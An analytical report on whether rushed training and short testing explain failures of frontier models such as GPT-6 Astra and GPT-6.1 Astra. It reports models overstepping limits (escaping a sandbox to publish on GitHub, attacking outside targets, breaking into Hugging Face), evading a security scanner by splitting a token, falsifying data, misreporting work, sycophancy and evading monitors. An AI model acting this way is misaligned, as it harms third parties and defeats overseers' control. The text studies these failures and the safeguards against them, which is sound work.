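Outside evaluators can test for failures that a developer overlooked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute reports vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. For some kinds of malicious request, though, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier.

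AISI also warns that it may underestimate what models can do, partly because other developers may build better software around them. On a software-engineering benchmark in late 2024, the best external software raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the strongest model in a basic setup. A capability gap found before release may therefore disappear when users give the model better tools.

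AISI tested Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises in which the model appeared to have internet access. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Its actions included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's own test with a planted server had found no attacks. The measured rate of misconduct therefore depends heavily on the scenario and the wording of the rules.

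Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification and might have concluded that the problem was gone.

Because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised the tests, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence for or against the model's alignment. AISI also had too little time to complete some of its planned tests.

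### A different model and a recognised test

Test results from a near-final checkpoint may not hold for the released model, because a few more RL steps can change a model's behavior a great deal, as they did in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues. Developers can reduce this risk by repeating the most important tests on the final weights, including some of those that outside evaluators ran.

Test results also depend on the instructions and safeguards around a model. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without its default policy, which tells them when to ask for approval. Without the policy, the rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra. With it, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. Testing only without the policy would have exaggerated how much safer the new product was.

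The other limit is evaluation awareness, which can grow during RL and make a model's behaviour look better than it is. In the Codex replay, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original recordings. Suppose Astra behaved well in every case it recognised as a test, and would otherwise have misbehaved in those cases as often as in the rest. Without that awareness, its severity-3 rate would rise only from 0.063% to about 0.069%. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore can't explain Astra's improvement over Sol, though the calculation doesn't account for awareness that Astra never mentioned.

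Astra expressed awareness of being tested far more often in Apollo's tests, in 41 to 51% of samples depending on the reasoning setting. Such awareness can also make a model's behavior look worse than it is. In AISI's cybersecurity simulation, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was fake, the results would be weaker evidence of how it would act on a real network. AISI doesn't yet know how much this suspicion affected Astra's behavior.

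### Tests after a set amount of training

Some developers have scheduled tests based on how much further they train a model. An early draft from OpenAI called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute generally means computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI was also to test versions it had fine-tuned to bring out the dangerous capability, in case ordinary prompts didn't reveal it.

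*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defends testing models each time compute doubles. It cites research in which models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and argues that a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less. A developer that tests at every doubling would test at least twice during a fivefold increase.

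A rule based on compute may work poorly for RL, because RL can change a model a great deal with relatively little training. Thirty of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's RL steps would use roughly 80 to 110 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the 30 trillion used in its pretraining. RL also uses compute to generate and grade attempts, but total compute would not come close to doubling. The model's DeepSWE score still rose by 14 points over the whole RL run. A developer could avoid this by also setting a maximum number of RL steps between tests.

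More recent commitments use other triggers for review. Under European rules, OpenAI has committed to review the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI's framework covers its released models and, for some risks, models it uses only internally. A six-month review schedule does little to control a training run that lasts a few weeks, so the developer needs separate rules for the run itself.

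### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a rule requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The developer would have to give reasons for believing that continuing is safe, so a lack of evidence would count against continuing, whereas a threshold rule lets a developer continue unless a test finds a dangerous result.

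OpenAI's proposal applies this approach to training as well as release, because a model can cause harm while it is still learning. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The table shows how a safety case for an RL run might use the three safeguards that Help Net Security describes.

| Claim | Possible evidence | How the claim could fail |
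|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach outside systems | Isolated computers and repeated attempts to escape | The testers miss an opening |
| Staff will notice and stop misconduct | Tests of the monitor on known violations | New kinds of misconduct look harmless |
| The model is unlikely to attempt serious harm | Conduct tests on earlier checkpoints and smaller runs | Conduct changes with further training |

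In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. This was a sensible precaution, but the larger run could still behave differently, so its safety case would need new evidence as training continued.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by November 2026. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a model must pass a safety review before internal use and again before public release. During research, when alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

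thezvi judged the proposal far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, but wasn't sure that it would be enough. The quality of a safety case depends on who checks it. OpenAI resumed frontier RL on October 1 after adding safeguards, as Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reported for Reuters. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

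## Case reports of hurried training and shortened testing

Several OpenAI models failed in 2025 and 2026, when the company was releasing new models quickly and outside testers complained of having too little time. Some of these failures are well documented, but whether haste caused them is harder to establish, because that requires knowing what OpenAI shortened, what its tests had shown and what else had changed.

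### A GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to reverse the update on April 28 because the new version was sycophantic. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update combined several changes to post-training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

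The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions.

In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention shortening the training run or the testing. More days of the same testing probably wouldn't have helped, because the model had learned to win users' approval, and a longer trial would only have measured that approval more precisely. A test for sycophancy or more attention to the testers who had noticed something wrong might have stopped the release.

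### Testing periods from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Also in April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests. One tester had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some o3 testers had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

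Automation is a reasonable answer for known risks, since software can run thousands of attempts in a day, but it helps less with faults nobody has thought to look for. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. But the newspaper didn't identify a fault in o3 that longer testing would have caught. METR described its own evaluation of o3 as relatively short, but still caught the model cheating on some tasks.

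Complaints continued in July 2026, when some outside testers said they were getting days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share a single rate-limited connection to the model.

| Model | Tester | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | One tester | Six months |
| o3 (2025) | Some testers | Less than a week |
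| Frontier models in mid-2026 | Some outside testers | Days, where they used to get weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | Three days |

These figures come from different people doing different work, so they don't form a steady trend. A short testing period can still include many trials. Apollo ran one of its simulated tasks 10,000 times in its three days with Astra.

A short testing period does more damage when usage is capped. Suppose four teams equally share a cap of 1,000 runs a day. In three days, each team gets 750 runs. If a team sees no failures, it can use the rule of three to rule out only failure rates above 0.4%. In three weeks, it would get 5,250 runs and could rule out rates above about 0.06%.

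More time wouldn't remove every obstacle to better testing. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Outside testers also depend on access that developers grant voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers therefore have to maintain good relations with the companies, and he attributed short testing periods and limited access to that dependence.

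Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should happen during training, because a misaligned model can do harm before release. Two of OpenAI's 2026 cases support this, since both involved models that had not yet been released to the public.

### Failures that took an hour to appear

One of those models was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI paused employees' access to the model after it failed in ways that the evaluations had not covered. OpenAI describes two of these failures in its account of July 20, 2026.

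The first case happened during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The competing model devised a new form of learning-rate decay that significantly improved the result. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a way through and then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but six later record-setting entries cited it.

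In the other case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A security scanner blocked its request because it contained an authentication token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

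Earlier models had stopped at such barriers. OpenAI could have run a half-hour test any number of times without detecting the GitHub escape. Checking each action separately would also have been a weak safeguard, because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

OpenAI doesn't report shortening this model's training or testing. It says its evaluations suited models that worked for shorter periods. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained the model on this skill, the model stayed aligned for longer. Some of the bad conduct may therefore have come from a capability gap that more training of the right kind could reduce, but OpenAI gives no figures showing how much.

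Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. The replays were imperfect because the model wouldn't necessarily repeat the same actions. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it began restoring access.

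### Staff warnings about hurried tests

A *New York Times* account of OpenAI, summarised by the Russian newspaper MK, contains the clearest allegation that deadlines affected testing. Months before the release of new models, two employees warned managers that the company had too little control over its tests. Managers demanded faster testing to meet the planned release dates. In internal messages, specialists worried that OpenAI was not testing its newest models enough for safety or capabilities. OpenAI did not add further protections in response.

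OpenAI's agents later escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Employees had also pointed out flaws in the software that the company used to manage security, and managers responded slowly or not at all. An OpenAI representative said that the company now takes all reports of vulnerabilities seriously, but this does not settle whether managers hurried the tests.

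The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a longer evaluation with the same weak containment would have given them more time to escape. If haste contributed, it was more likely because staff had too little time to secure the test environment. The employees' warnings make this plausible, but confirming it would require knowing which protections they had asked for and whether those would have stopped the attack.

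### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI then paused some of its training. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the September pause.

| Period | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in the summer | Certain frontier training, including some of Astra's | The Hugging Face attack | Stronger isolation and network controls, more monitoring, stricter alignment requirements |
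| Until August 28 | A large RL run | The same attack | Higher safety and security requirements for training environments |
| Late September to October 1 | Training, evaluation and other tool use by its most capable models | An agent slipped through a gap in network restrictions | No live internet access during frontier training |

In September, within about a month of the August restart, an agent got past the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot despite the summer's changes. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI then said it would continue training only once its test environments were secure enough to contain its models and it could monitor them live. New monitoring software was meant to flag odd behaviour within 15 minutes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI's target in August had been 30 minutes.

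By November, OpenAI had three barriers around models in training. Sandboxes restricted what a model could do, virtual machines separated its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The company also extended its monitoring to every internal use of frontier models that involved tools.

A pause by itself doesn't shorten training, since the run can resume from a checkpoint. The changes OpenAI made during the pauses could affect the finished model more. For example, a model without live internet access can't practise on real websites during RL, so the developer has to simulate them or accept less practice.

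### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before release because the model's conduct had become worse. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month, a pace that Gangwar (2026) called breakneck in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but said on September 28 that it would not.

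Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* why the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a detailed Greek report on the interview, the model wrote better than earlier models and was better at completing demanding tasks without human help. It was also less likely to stop before finishing a job, which the industry calls being "lazy".

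GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

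OpenAI's internal tests found these faults before release, and the coverage does not describe a shortened test or a truncated training run. OpenAI treated the decision to cancel the model as separate from the September pause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

It is unclear how much worse the model had become. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined "scope" or "authorisation". The company's description would fit a rise in misconduct from 0.05% of tasks to 0.1%, but also a rise from 1% to 20%.

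GPT-6 Astra was also hard to match. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI highlighted a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, so a successor could at best equal that result. If OpenAI chose to release GPT-6 Astra partly because its scores were unusually good, the next model would probably score slightly worse by chance alone. Jain's description suggests a larger problem than that, but nobody outside the company can check this without failure rates.

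### Too little training or the wrong reward

Jain said there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing lazy behaviour when it meets an obstacle. This suggests an explanation other than haste. If OpenAI rewarded the model for finishing more tasks, it may also have taught the model to push past obstacles it should have respected.

An invented example shows how this could happen. An agent meets a barrier it isn't allowed to bypass. If it stops and asks, the grader gives it 0.3 points for partial work. If it bypasses the barrier, it finishes the task 80% of the time and earns 1 point, but a monitor sometimes catches the violation and deducts 1 point.

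| Share of violations caught | Average reward for going ahead | Reward for asking | What RL makes more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.3 | Going ahead |
| 60% | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.3 | Asking |

A longer run would make the model's conduct worse under the weaker monitor, where stopping early would limit the damage, but better under the stronger one. Dishonest reporting could also grow over a longer run if the grader relied on the agent's own account of its work, because the agent could avoid the penalty by hiding a violation.

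OpenAI planned to find the root cause of the fault and then run RL that rewards the correct behaviour, starting from the same base model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If the fault came from too little training, continuing the same training for longer should reduce it. The plan to change the rewards instead suggests that OpenAI suspected what the model had learned in RL more than how long it had trained, though the company has not said so.

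Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds outside those tests.

### The claim that it trained in a week

A commentator reviewing GPT-6 Astra's safety report inferred that OpenAI could do most of GPT-6.1 Astra's training within a week. The commentator relied on a September statement from OpenAI that it had been training a new internal model since August 28. By September 5, that model had helped produce a major mathematical result. OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra took a week to train, and its statement doesn't establish this.

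OpenAI did not say that the internal model was GPT-6.1 Astra. August 28 is also when OpenAI restarted a large RL run after the summer pause. If that run produced the internal model, the eight days exclude its pretraining and any RL from before the pause. Training was still under way when OpenAI made the statement, so if the run led to GPT-6.1 Astra, the run could have lasted several weeks before the company cancelled the release on September 28.

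Confirming the one-week figure wouldn't show that the model was undertrained, because calendar time doesn't measure the amount of training. Judging whether the run was short would require its number of steps, the length OpenAI had planned, and evidence of whether the model's behavior was improving or getting worse when training stopped.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, with their internet access cut off. If the October 1 restart included Astra's training run, OpenAI had 47 days for the remaining RL and final tests.

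OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The same post compares GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model that OpenAI had already released, so the company had shelved only the Astra version of GPT-6.1.

GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported its work, according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". One of OpenAI's two stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was that it gave misleading accounts of its work, so the extra seven weeks had not fully solved that problem. OpenAI also found that the new model resisted jailbreaks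 less well. The company adjusted which high-risk requests the model would refuse, but this only partly made up for the decline.

The similar scores may also overstate how well the new model behaves. It showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that evaluations become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score means developers are falling behind. That is plausible but unproven, since greater awareness of tests doesn't always make a model behave better in them.

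The cause of the original regression remains unknown. On November 18, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This explains the delay but not why the model's conduct had worsened, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the result of the investigation that Jain described. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't reveal the cause either. OpenAI had more time, but it had also changed its alignment requirements, monitoring and training environment, and any of these could have affected the result.

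### Missing successes and missing comparisons

A hurried release that goes well seldom becomes a case report. Readers hear about hurried releases that failed, but not about how many succeeded. Suppose that haste has no effect and one release in ten fails regardless. If 90 of every 100 releases are hurried, the failures look like this:

| | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 90 | 10 |
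| Failures | 9 | 1 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 10% |

Nine of the ten failures followed haste, although haste caused none of them, so looking only at failures would show a strong pattern. Finding out whether haste matters also requires the failure rate among unhurried releases, but there are few recent frontier releases that everyone would call unhurried.

Selective reporting can also hide harm. A developer that tests for less time finds fewer faults, so it withdraws fewer models. GPT-6.1 Astra became known as a failure because OpenAI found its faults in testing and disclosed them. A less careful developer might have released a similar model, and its faults would have become public only if users noticed them.

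Greater capability can also lead to both haste and failure. As models become more capable, developers have more to gain from releasing them quickly, and the models can fail in new ways, such as by persistently looking for a way out of a sandbox for an hour. Haste and failures would then increase together even if neither caused the other.

Comparison runs could distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI could start from the checkpoint before GPT-6.1 Astra's last stage of RL and train some copies for different numbers of steps with the same rewards, and others for the same number of steps with different rewards. If behavior improved with more steps, the model had trained too little, and if it improved only when the rewards changed, length was not the main problem. Beigi and colleagues compared different rewards in this way, but no such comparison is public for GPT-4o or GPT-6.1 Astra.

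The effect of testing time would be much easier to measure than that of training time, because testing doesn't change the model. Evaluators with several months of access could record the day they found each fault, then count how many they would have missed by stopping after three days or three weeks. One person's recollection that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities surfaced only after two months is a single observation of this kind, about an old model.
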